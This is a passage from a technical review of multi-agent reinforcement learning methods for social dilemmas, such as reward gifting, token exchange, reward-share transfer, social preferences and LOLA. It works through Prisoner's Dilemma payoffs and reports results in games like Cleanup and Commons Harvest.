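The next method does take gifts out of the giver's own reward. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) present LASE, whose agents give away part of whatever they have just earned. With two agents, the share that an agent gives its co-player is

(value of the actions taken − value expected before seeing the co-player's action) / (best value − worst value).

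The best and worst values are those the co-player could have produced by choosing a different action. With more agents, LASE divides each share by the number of co-players. Negative shares become zero, so a co-player that did worse than expected gets nothing. An agent forms its expectation by simulating what the co-player can see and predicting its action. The agent needs to see the co-player's actions but not its rewards.

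Kong and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. Suppose each agent expects the other to cooperate 60% of the time. An agent whose partner cooperates then gives away 40% of its reward. Two cooperators exchange equal gifts, so each still ends up with 1. A lone defector gives 0.48 to the cooperator and receives nothing, which leaves it with 0.72, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

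Agents share less of their reward as their partners' cooperation becomes more predictable. If each agent were certain that its partner would cooperate, neither would give anything for cooperation, and a defector could keep the full 1.2. This probably explains why LASE agents in the repeated game settled on cooperating about 93% of the time rather than always.

The formula also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. LASE has no effect in the running example because a lone defector earns 0, and so has nothing to share, while two cooperators swap equal parts of a loss. An agent still gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Adding 2 to every payoff would leave the dilemma unchanged but give the defector something to share.

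Kong and colleagues tested LASE in four grid games with five training runs each. LASE agents came close to the maximum total reward in versions of the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift Game. They also did well in the Coin Game and Cleanup, but fell short of agents trained on the group's total reward. LIO performed poorly in all four games. Its failure in Cleanup conflicts with Yang and colleagues' result, but Kong and colleagues used four agents instead of two and removed the cleaning beam, so agents had to walk to each piece of waste. They also point out that LIO's maximum gift must be set by hand for each game.

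In one run of Cleanup, a single LASE agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game, but the other three gave it gifts of reward. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, the LASE group scored 0.80 after gifts, compared with 0.50 for the agents trained on the group's total reward. In another test, one LASE agent joined three ordinary learners, and its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. LASE agents also gave more to a scripted cleaner than to a scripted free rider.

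These results show that the sharing formula can influence other learners without rewarding exploitation, but not that a selfish agent would choose to share. A LASE agent doesn't set its shares to increase its own reward, so its owner might gain by switching the formula off.

### MATE: tokens of fixed value

In MATE, agents judge their own situation instead of their co-players' actions. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* and extended the work in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). All tokens have the same value x, and agents exchange them in two phases:

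1. An agent whose latest reward is at least as high as its average so far sends a token to each neighbour.
2. Each neighbour adds x to its own latest reward. If the result is at least as high as its own average, it replies with a reward of x. Otherwise it replies with a penalty of x.

A second version of the test replaces the average with a learned estimate of future reward. In both versions, agents need to exchange only the tokens, not their rewards or objectives.

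In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026), an agent learns from its game reward plus the largest token it received and the reply to its own token. The formula subtracts nothing for the tokens an agent sends.

Suppose two agents in the running example have been acting at random, so each averages −1.5 from the game, and x is 1. If both cooperate, both are above average and accept each other's tokens, so each gets −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. If only one defects, the defector sends a token, but the cooperator has just −3 + 1 = −2 and replies with a penalty. If both defect, neither sends anything. The payoffs become:

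| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 if the other agent cooperates and no worse if it defects. In this example, the token x has to be worth at least 1 and less than 1.5. Below 1, some fear would remain, because a lone cooperator would do worse than a defector. At 1.5 or more, even an exploited cooperator would reach its average, accept the token and reward the defector.

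MATE could also preserve defection that has already become settled. Phan and colleagues count an unchanged reward as an improvement to preserve existing cooperation, but two agents that have always defected each get exactly their average reward of −2, so they also pass the test and send and accept tokens. MATE is therefore easier to justify for guiding learners from random play towards cooperation than for rescuing a group that has stopped cooperating.

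Phan and colleagues report significantly more cooperation with MATE than with earlier peer-incentive methods in three social dilemmas. They also examine agents that depart from the protocol, communication failures and different token values. *MEDIATE* (2024) builds on MATE and aims to remove the need to choose a token value in advance.

### DRIVE: incentives that grow with the rewards

A token that works at one reward scale may fail at another. If every payoff in the running example triples, a lone cooperator gets −9 and mutual defectors get −6 each. A token of 1 raises the lone cooperator's payoff only to −8, so that agent still does better by defecting. LIO has a similar limit, because the gap between its gifts for cooperation and defection would have to exceed 3, the largest gift that Yang and colleagues allowed in this game.

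DRIVE avoids this by using differences between the agents' rewards as incentives. In the running example, if one agent repeatedly exploits another, the exchange swaps their rewards of 0 and −3. If all rewards are tripled, it swaps 0 and −9. Altmann and colleagues prove that the swap makes cooperation better whatever the other agent does, and that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change this.

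The full swap happens only after exploitation has pulled the victim's average reward down to −3. In general, a lone defector ends up with its victim's average reward. After a long period of cooperation, this average is close to −1, so a single defection earns almost the same as cooperating. DRIVE therefore removes the gain from an isolated defection but penalizes the defector heavily only if exploitation continues.

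Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Commons Harvest with twelve. They ran each method 20 times per game. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE produced the most cooperation in both versions of the Coin Game and in Commons Harvest. DRIVE was slightly ahead in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE in Commons Harvest.

Further tests changed the reward scale during training in four ways. Rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, jumped to ten times it before rising in steps, or oscillated while fading towards zero. DRIVE maintained cooperation under the first three changes. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped when rewards came close to zero and the dilemma briefly disappeared, then recovered. MATE kept its level of cooperation only in Commons Harvest with steadily growing rewards,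 and in some cases did worse than ordinary independent learners. LIO held up in the four-player Coin Game but deteriorated in the other games.

This is good evidence that DRIVE needs less tuning, but it doesn't show that the other methods can't cooperate at a different scale, because Altmann and colleagues kept MATE's token at 1 and LIO's maximum gift unchanged throughout. A designer who knew the new scale could have adjusted both.

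The changes also affected all agents equally. When agents earn different amounts for reasons unrelated to defection, reward differences can mislead, because an agent that is better at its task would look like an exploiter. Suppose one agent steadily earns 5 and its only neighbour steadily earns 1. Both do as well as they expected, so both report their rewards, and each applies the other's response. The first agent then learns from a reward of −3 and the second from 9, even if neither has exploited the other.

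According to Altmann and colleagues, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector in larger groups, but the defector can still escape the penalty by not reporting its own reward.

### Who pays for the gifts?

The methods differ in whether the reward a recipient gains is deducted from another agent's. The table shows the total reward that two agents learn from when both cooperate in the running example. The game itself always gives them a total of −2.

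| Method | Who bears the cost? | Total reward used for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gifting | The giver | −2 |
| Gifting from a budget | Nobody | −2 plus any gifts |
| LIO | Nobody | −2 plus any gifts, up to 4 |
| LASE | The giver | −2 |
| MATE with x = 1 | Nobody | 2 |
| DRIVE | The other agent | −2 |

Ranking the methods by these totals would put MATE well above DRIVE, even though the agents behave identically. Altmann and colleagues avoid this by measuring behaviour, such as the proportion of collected coins that match the collector's colour. The figure for DRIVE holds only for two agents, because in larger groups its exchanges can also create reward.

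Free gifts also leave it unclear whether agents could afford to pay for cooperation. In the running example they could, since the giver gains 2 from the other agent's cooperation and needs to give only slightly more than 1 to get it. This is harder in larger groups. In Zhu and colleagues' ten-player public goods game, a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.15 to each player, so a contributor needs gifts of more than 0.85 to come out ahead. No other player would pay that much alone for a gain of 0.15. All nine could benefit by splitting the payment at just under 0.1 each, but each would rather let the others pay.

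Giving up reward to encourage cooperation thus becomes a social dilemma of its own, like giving up reward to punish. MATE avoids this by creating new tokens instead of taking them from the giver's reward, and LIO largely avoids it by deducting little or nothing from the giver. LASE deducts gifts from the giver's reward, but a fixed formula sets how much each agent gives, so agents can't learn to leave the giving to others.

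## How much of their reward must agents exchange?

Agents can leave the giving to others because they decide during play whether to give. Under reward exchange, they instead commit before play to pass on a fixed share of whatever they earn. Unlike a payment under a contract, this share doesn't depend on what anyone does. Each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, each ends up with

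s × (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

Exchanging rewards does not change their total. When agents keep less of their own reward, each has a larger stake in the others' success and a smaller one in its own, so the aim is to find the largest share they can keep and still cooperate.

### Keeping two thirds

In the running example, a lone defector earns 0 and its partner earns −3. After the exchange, the defector has −3(1 − s) and the cooperator has −3s. Two agents that make the same move swap equal amounts, so nothing changes for them. The row player's payoffs become:

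| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3s |
| **Defect** | −3(1 − s) | −2 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if −1 ≥ −3(1 − s), which means s ≤ 2/3. Against a defector, the condition is −3s ≥ −2, which also means s ≤ 2/3. The limit is the same in both cases because cooperating always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. After the exchange, the agent keeps a share s of its own reward and receives a share 1 − s of its partner's, so cooperating changes its total reward by 2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s.

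Agents that keep exactly 2/3 of their reward are indifferent between the two moves, so in practice they have to keep slightly less. How much less also affects learning, because the slope of an agent's expected payoff in its own probability of cooperating is 2 − 3s. The slope is −1 for independent learners, who keep everything, and 0.5 for agents that keep half. For agents that keep 65%, it is only 0.05, so they would learn to cooperate very slowly.

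### The smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, use this limit to measure how hard a dilemma is. They count a dilemma as resolved when every agent's part in a welfare-maximising outcome is its best move whatever the others do. This is stricter than requiring an equilibrium, but agents don't have to predict each other. The symmetrical self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while an equal exchange of the rest still resolves the dilemma. It is 2/3 in the running example and 3/4 in the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 3.

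In the dilemmas the paper covers, cooperation always raises the group's total reward, so s* is never below 1/n. If agents keep 1/n of their reward, each receives the average reward and does best by maximizing the total.

Equal exchange can waste reward on agents that have little influence on the giver. Willis and colleagues therefore also let each agent choose a different share for each recipient. The general self-interest level, g*, is the largest share that every agent can be sure of keeping under the best such arrangement. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, finds it by maximising a number z under these conditions:

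- Every agent keeps at least z of its own reward.
- All shares lie between 0 and 1, and each agent's shares add up to 1.
- For every combination of the others' moves, no agent gains by switching from cooperation to defection after the transfers.

In one of the paper's examples, a three-player game with irregular payoffs, agent 1 can raise its own reward from 1 to 8 by defecting when agent 2 cooperates and agent 3 defects. This costs each of the others 4. Under equal exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and splits the rest equally between the other two. Agent 1 then keeps 7s of its gain and bears a share (1 − s)/2 of each loss, so it is willing to cooperate if 7s ≤ 4(1 − s). This means s can be at most 4/11, or about 0.36. In the linear program's solution, agents 2 and 3 each send 43% of their reward to agent 1 and only 9% to each other, while agent 1 sends 21% to agent 2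 and 30% to agent 3. All three can then keep 49%.

The reduction can be larger when each agent affects only a few others. Suppose agents stand in a circle, and each can give up 1 unit of reward to provide 3 to the next agent. If each agent sends a quarter of its reward to the agent that helps it, no agent gains by refusing to help, however large the circle is. Each agent then keeps 3/4 of its own reward. If agents must instead share equally with all the others, the most each can keep falls to 3/5 with three agents and 1/4 with ten.

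The linear program has to check every combination of moves, so each additional player roughly tripled the computation time. The program took 86 seconds with 17 players.

The smallest transfer may not be fair. Willis and colleagues triple one player's rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual cooperation gives 9 to the high earner and 3 to the other player. Each player can keep at most half of its own reward. The high earner needs to send only 1/18 of its reward to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but it can't keep the remaining 4/9, because it would then prefer to defect. If the partner gets this surplus, both end up with 6. That is still more than the 3 the high earner gets under mutual defection, but it may object to the split. The paper suggests having a third party divide the surplus among the players that cooperated. This would restore some of the high earner's income, but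 someone would have to check who cooperated, as under a contract with payments.

### Thresholds in Commons Harvest and Cleanup

A payoff table for Cleanup would need an entry for every combination of policies, so the linear program can't be used there. Willis and Luck had proposed a qualitative way to find the threshold by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, replaced it with a statistical procedure:

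1. Train one agent alone, then add others one at a time, with no exchange. This teaches the agents how the environment works and usually leaves them in a selfish equilibrium.
2. Continue training while lowering s in stages.
3. Find the value of s with the highest average total reward.
4. Choose the largest s whose average is not significantly worse.

The test is demanding because agents start from selfish policies. If they abandon those policies once they exchange enough reward, the selfish equilibrium has probably disappeared. The study used PPO, with five training runs for each environment from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes.

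| Environment | Agents | Estimated s* |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | From 0.29 to just under 0.33 |
| Cleanup | 7 | From 0.25 to just under 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, as it was not a social dilemma |

In Commons Harvest, the group's average total jumped from 295 apples when agents kept 33% of their reward to 540 when they kept 29%. In Cleanup, the total rose more gradually, and one agent became a full-time cleaner. When each agent keeps 25% of its reward (s = 0.25), it also receives 12.5% of every other agent's. If the six others each eat 100 apples, the cleaner gets 75 and each of them gets 87.5.

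The apparent difference between the two games is weak evidence that Cleanup is harder. Willis and colleagues ruled out 0.29 for Cleanup because its total was worse than the best total (p = 0.06, below their cut-off of 0.1). With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

The estimates also depend on what the learners can achieve. In Commons Harvest, a single agent collected more alone than seven agents did at any level of exchange, so even the "cooperative" groups were far from the true maximum. When training started from agents that had only played alone, rather than from selfish groups, agents also learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more of their own reward than the estimated threshold, though more slowly. The threshold therefore reflects how much exchange these learners need to escape a bad equilibrium, and a group that starts elsewhere may need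 less.

Exchanging rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms, where agents choose between red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, and others that also reward the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent benefits in the long run from eating the green ones, whose reward everyone shares. Agents trained with PPO did not learn to do this unless they were introduced gradually. Their low rewards came from this failure to learn, which changing the incentives could not fix.

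### Trading reward shares

The studies described so far impose the exchange on the agents. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) lets agents decide whether to share, in a repeated game with the running example's payoffs. When the environment always split rewards equally, agents learned to cooperate. When agents chose in every round whether to share, and sharing required both to agree, they learned to defect.

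The paper explains this by saying that defecting without sharing is dominant, which isn't quite true. If its partner defects but shares, an agent gets −1.5 by cooperating and sharing, instead of −2. But that partner could refuse to share and keep its full 0. Once agents learn this, nobody shares, and they have no reason to cooperate.

Share trading worked better. Each agent starts with all the shares in its own reward. In every round, it makes its move in the game and can also offer to swap some of its shares for its partner's, or to swap them back. Both agents must agree to a trade. With trades of 50%, agents first drifted towards defection but eventually reached mutual cooperation. With trades of 10%, they also cooperated, and holding about 40% of their own reward and 60% of their partner's seemed to keep them from defecting. That 40% is well below the two thirds of their own reward they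 could have kept.

The requirement for consent probably explains the difference. An agent that shares round by round can exploit its partner and refuse to share in the same round. But once agents have traded shares, each can get its own back only if its partner agrees, so the trade works as a commitment.

Kölle and colleagues also tested a small version of Cleanup in which one agent starts in the river and the other near the apples. Without sharing rewards, the agents earned very little. When they split rewards equally, the agent by the river cleaned and the other collected apples, and learning was less volatile than with LIO. In another version, each agent named before play the share of its reward it wanted to keep, and both kept the higher of the two shares. The agents again divided the work, but it was unclear whether their joint reward of about 11 was stable.

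This is a market without prices, since agents always swap equal percentages. That suits a symmetric game, but in Cleanup a share in the apple collector's reward is worth much more than a share in the cleaner's. The collector gains from an equal swap only if the swap leads to more cleaning. Kölle and colleagues suggest adding a broker that sets prices, and leave open whether agents can always find a stable allocation.

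### RUSP: exchange as training

Exchanging reward during training can also change how agents behave after the exchange ends. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, divides agents into random groups at the start of each training episode and gives agents in the same group random shares in each other's reward. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these shares and how noisy it is. In the tests, agents earn only their own reward.

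An agent that doesn't know whether its partner has a stake in its success has to judge from the partner's behaviour. Baker proposes that this uncertainty teaches agents to reciprocate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfishly trained agents ended up defecting, while RUSP agents cooperated with each other. RUSP agents also defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The payoffs were those of the running example, doubled and then raised by 4, which leaves the dilemma unchanged.

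Uncertainty about group membership matters as well as reward sharing. When groups shared rewards almost equally and agents knew exactly who belonged to which group, reciprocity never emerged. This makes sense because an agent that already knows its partner is a teammate has no need to watch how that partner behaves.

RUSP agents also learned a simple form of reputation. Three agents took turns playing in pairs while the one left out watched. An agent that had only watched was more likely to defect against a partner it had seen defecting. In a harder test, agents had to remember a partner they had cooperated with earlier and prefer it to a constant defector. They did so imperfectly, and only if they had often trained against older versions of themselves.

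In a game where five agents had to pair up, RUSP agents formed stable pairs, while selfish agents earned nothing. In Oasis, a physical simulation with enough food for two of its three agents, RUSP agents earned more on average and died less often. However, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two kept it away from the food. The average reward alone would not show this. Baker notes that the tests involved small groups and that learning in Oasis was slow, with 1,000 training iterations taking about 3.8 million episodes.

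RUSP needs no enforcement after training, which makes it attractive for agents that will later interact with unfamiliar ones. But a designer must control the rewards of all the agents during training, and an owner can later retrain one of them to be selfish.

### D3C: learning the shares

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) has agents adjust their shares as they learn, in order to reduce the price of anarchy. This is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest achievable total loss, where a loss is a reward with its sign reversed. A value of 1 means that selfishness does no harm. In the running example, the total loss is 4 when both agents defect and 2 when both cooperate, so the price of anarchy is 2.

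Agents can't calculate this ratio in a complex game, because they would need to know all the equilibria. Gemp and colleagues derive an upper bound that covers only the policies near the agents' current ones, and split it into a separate objective for each agent. For reinforcement learners, this leads to a simple procedure:

1. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its own reward.
2. It changes its shares slightly at random and trains with them for a while.
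3. If its return falls during this trial, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged.

Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the exchange creates no reward. The agents must broadcast their rewards, but not their policies.

The clearest test is a traffic network with four drivers, where each commute takes 65 minutes until a shortcut opens. Each driver then saves time by taking the shortcut, but if all four do, each commute takes 80 minutes. Ordinary learners ended up at 80 minutes, while D3C agents stayed close to the best possible average. In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, D3C lowered the price of anarchy from 10/9 to 1. The gain is modest because selfish play in that game is only about 11% worse than the optimum.

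D3C also came close to the best total reward in the Coin Game, although the agents sometimes went back to defecting for a while. During one such period, they shifted their shares back towards their own reward. In Cleanup with five agents, D3C increased both total and individual rewards compared with selfish training. Agents trained on the group's total reward always left two agents to clean and earn nothing, whereas D3C agents took turns cleaning and all earned something.

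It is less clear that a selfish agent would want to follow the procedure. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that the exchange creates no extra reward. They argue that agents would take part voluntarily because they start out selfish, are penalized for moving away from selfishness, and do better in the experiments. But the penalty was zero in every experiment except the Coin Game, where it was tiny. The remaining argument is that everyone gains when everyone takes part, which is true of cooperation in any social dilemma.

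### Who would join, and who would check?

In the two-player running example, a selfish agent has the same reason to join an exchange as to sign a contract. It gets −1 instead of −2, as long as the agreement binds both agents before they act.

Refusing to exchange rewards can benefit an agent in larger groups, as refusing did with Ivanov and colleagues' unconstrained mediator. In a three-player game from the 2023 paper, an agent earns 1 by defecting, or gives 1.5 to each of the others by cooperating. All three get 3 if everyone cooperates and 1 if nobody does. When two agents exchange rewards and the third stays out, the pair can still make cooperation worthwhile for themselves if each keeps no more than 60% of its own reward. Each of them then gets 1.5, while the outsider defects and gets 4, more than the 3 it would get by joining. The agents can prevent this by making the exchange take effect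 only if all of them join, provided that the pair wouldn't exchange rewards without the third anyway.

An agent's expectations about its partner can also prevent an exchange. Willis and colleagues point out that in Chicken, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate can earn 4 by defecting but only 3 under an exchange that makes both cooperate, so it has no reason to agree.

Proposed ways to enforce the exchange include legal contracts, smart contracts that run automatically on a blockchain, and programs that can inspect one another before they act. Enforcement requires a measure of what each agent earned, in a currency that all of them value equally. An agent that hides one unit of reward keeps all of it instead of a share s, so it gains 1 − s.

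The temptation to hide reward grows with the group, because agents usually have to give away more. In Zhu and colleagues' ten-player public goods game, a contributor loses a net 0.85 and each of the others gains 0.15. If every agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, contributing changes an agent's reward by −0.85s + 0.15(1 − s) = 0.15 − s. Contributing therefore lowers an agent's reward if agents keep more than 15%. At that threshold, an agent gains 0.85 by hiding a unit of reward, compared with 0.33 at the two-player threshold of 2/3.

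Keeping so little also weakens the incentive to work. If an agent keeps 15% of the reward it produces, it gains nothing from a task when the effort, which it bears alone, outweighs that 15%. Learning also becomes harder, as it does with a common reward, because most of what an agent receives depends on what others did. In the 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues got slightly better results at the estimated threshold than with a fully shared reward, and suggest that the larger personal stake made learning easier. They tested at most seven agents, so it is unclear how well equal exchange would work with hundreds. Sending reward only to the agents that matter most would help if each agent affects just a few neighbours, but not if all agents affect each other equally, as in a public goods game.

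## How do social preferences and co-player shaping differ from these mechanisms?

Social preferences and co-player shaping change only the learner, not the game, so they need no payments, contracts or public records. Social preferences make an agent's objective depend on others' rewards, while a shaping agent still maximizes only its own reward but anticipates how its co-players' policies will change.

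### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues took inequity aversion, the best-known social preference, from a model in behavioural economics. In a group of N agents, an agent with reward rᵢ learns from

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others (envy), and the β term penalises it for earning more (guilt). Competitive altruism uses a term of the same form, but it compares contributions rather than rewards. In the running example, the row player's payoffs become:

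| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1 | −3 − 3α |
| **Defect** | −3β | −2 |

If the guilt weight β is above 1/3, exploiting a cooperator is worth less than −1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator gets at most −3, and envy lowers this. Guilt removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator (greed) but not the incentive to defect against a defector (fear), which turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Two agents that start by choosing at random will learn to cooperate only if β is above 2/3 + α, where α is the envy weight.

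Simple altruism removes both greed and fear if an agent gives its partner's reward more than half the weight of its own. But this agent also cooperates with a partner that always defects, whereas a guilty agent does better by defecting in return.

Envy becomes useful when agents can punish. Suppose an exploited cooperator can give up 0.5 of its own reward to take 1.1 from the defector, enough to make defection unprofitable. Punishing narrows the gap between their rewards from 3 to 2.4, so the cooperator prefers to punish if α, its weight on envy, is above 5/6. Envy thus gives agents a motive to punish, which CNM has to provide through a special reward.

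In Cleanup and Commons Harvest, agents collect rewards at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Every agent has to see everyone's total. An apple stays in the total for many steps and adds to the penalty at each one, which probably explains why a guilt weight of only 0.05 worked. If totals shrink by 5% per step, one apple contributes a total of 20 units of inequality over time, and guilt weighted at 0.05 then cancels the apple's whole value.

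With five guilty agents in Cleanup, two cleaned consistently and the group earned much more than selfish agents did. Guilt helped only slightly in Commons Harvest. Envy was more useful there, since a single envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining the others, although the fines used up a large amount of reward. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for staying in the field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

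When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty, it stopped working, which suggests that it helps partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, since most of the group must be guilty for cooperation to succeed in Cleanup. In a separate two-player test, guilty agents gave away apples from their own store when this could only reduce their reward.

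### Social Value Orientation

Social Value Orientation (SVO) lets a designer choose how an agent balances its own reward against others' rewards, whereas inequity aversion always favours equal rewards. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) adapts SVO from social psychology. It represents the balance as an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between this angle and the target the designer chose. A target of 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means all reward goes to the others.

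Suppose we add 3 to every payoff in the running example, so that none is negative, and an agent loses m for each 45° it is off target. With a target of 45°, mutual defection carries no penalty and remains an equilibrium, as it does under inequity aversion. With a target of 90°, cooperating is better whatever the partner does if m is above 1.

McKee and colleagues mainly studied mixed populations. In two Markov games, agents trained among co-players with different targets learned policies that performed better and generalised more widely than those learned in uniform groups.

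Both preferences can backfire when agents earn different amounts for reasons unrelated to cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the running example in which the second agent gets 5 less in every outcome. This agent earns less than its partner even when it exploits them, so the guilt penalty never applies to it. Defecting narrows the gap by 3, so envy adds 3α to its gain from defecting. The first agent is always ahead, so when β is above 1/3 it does best to cooperate even while the second agent exploits it.

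Demir and colleagues found similar problems in Commons Harvest when half of ten agents earned 1.5 per apple and the others 0.5. The low earners stopped moving under inequity aversion and aimed their beams at the high earners under SVO. The proposed remedy compares each agent's running total with its own highest and lowest totals so far, lets designers weight the preference differently for each agent, and has agents share what they know about others' totals. These changes stopped the targeted attacks and made the harvest more sustainable.

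### Combining altruism with fairness

The method in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, called AFP, gives an agent with one co-player the utility

(a × R_own^ρ + (1 − a) × R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where each R is a future return, a is the agent's selfishness, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1 this is simply a weighted sum.

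Preferences for altruism and equality can work against each other. In the running example with 3 added to every payoff and a = 0.3, the value used in the experiments, defecting against a defector is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3 × 0.7^(1/ρ). Cooperating is therefore worth 1.66 at ρ = 0.6 but only 0.50 at ρ = 0.2, so a strong preference for equality restores the incentive to defect against a defector (fear) that altruism had removed. AFP also handles losses separately, in a way that makes agents prefer unequal losses. With the original payoffs and ρ = 0.2, exploiting a cooperator is worth −0.50, while mutual cooperation is worth −1.

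The experiments avoided most of this problem because rewards were mostly positive. In a two-agent version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both AFP agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents. AFP pairs earned a combined 0.31 per step, against 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.18 for agents trained on their average reward. AFP also earned the most in Commons Harvest, but that comparison used a single random seed. The paper appeared in 2026, but its citation line lists a 2022 conference, which may explain why it compares AFP only with older methods.

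### Judging others by one's own rewards

All of these preferences use information about other agents' rewards, which real agents may not share. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) replaces this information with an estimate. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies the same model to the observations and actions of others. In Escape Room, for example, an agent that has earned 10 at the open door can infer that another agent standing there has earned 10 too.

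The agent can include these estimates in its reward or use them to weight its policy updates directly. One version also estimates the future reward the agent itself would receive in the other's position. With five agents in Escape Room, the best self-referenced agents reached the maximum total reward of 17, while selfish agents never learned to pull the lever.

In Cleanup with five agents, altruistic agents that saw the true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion and the look-ahead collected about 12% less but shared the cleaning and the apples almost equally. They also beat inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards.

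The look-ahead probably explains most of this result, so it doesn't show that estimated rewards are better than true ones. Without the look-ahead, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. When agents saw only part of the map, the same look-ahead destroyed cooperation among inequity-averse agents, whether they used true or estimated rewards. Altruistic agents that used their estimates to weight policy updates kept cooperating.

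In Commons Harvest, altruistic self-referenced agents achieved twice the total of selfish agents, but less than altruistic agents that used true rewards. The method also assumes that similar events are worth similar amounts to everyone. When two of the five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as much, the others couldn't detect this. The agents don't need each other's rewards, but they need each other's observations during training, which competing firms may be just as reluctant to share.

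### LOLA: one step ahead of the co-player

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's return when the two agents' policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to increase this return, while LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues, increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (slope of V₂ in θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the co-player's next learning step and η is the step size. The step depends on θ₁, so the agent can choose a policy that usefully steers the co-player's learning. LIO applies the same idea to gifts of reward from one agent to another.

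In a single round of the running example, LOLA changes nothing. The co-player's payoff has a slope of −1 with respect to its own probability of cooperating, whatever the first agent does, so the first agent can't influence the co-player's learning step.

When the game is repeated, the first agent can influence what its partner learns. Suppose the first agent cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and with probability b after its partner defects, while the partner ignores past moves. If the partner cooperates once more, it loses 1 now and gains 2(a − b) on average in the next round, so the slope of its expected return becomes −1 + 2γ(a − b). With γ = 0.96, the discount factor Foerster and colleagues used, the partner learns to cooperate once a − b exceeds 0.52. An ordinary gradient step lowers both a and b, because cooperating reduces the first agent's own payoff. LOLA's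 extra term raises a and lowers b, which moves the first agent towards tit-for-tat.

Over 50 runs with exact gradients, 81% of LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat, compared with 21% for independent learners. Foerster and colleagues also had the two kinds of learner play each other. The table shows the row agent's average reward per round.

| | Other learns independently | Other uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
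| **Learns independently** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An owner who wants only reward should therefore choose LOLA whichever method the other owner has chosen. Owners have no such incentive to choose social preferences, because an owner gains by replacing a guilty agent with a selfish one, at least until the partner learns to defect as well. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that anticipates a LOLA learner's steps. It got −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 it would have got by using LOLA itself, so an owner would gain nothing by switching to it from LOLA. They did not test opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit LOLA.

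LOLA needs detailed knowledge of the co-player. The basic version needs access to the co-player's parameters and assumes that the co-player learns by simple gradient steps. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour, not far above the 50% expected from agents that take every coin.

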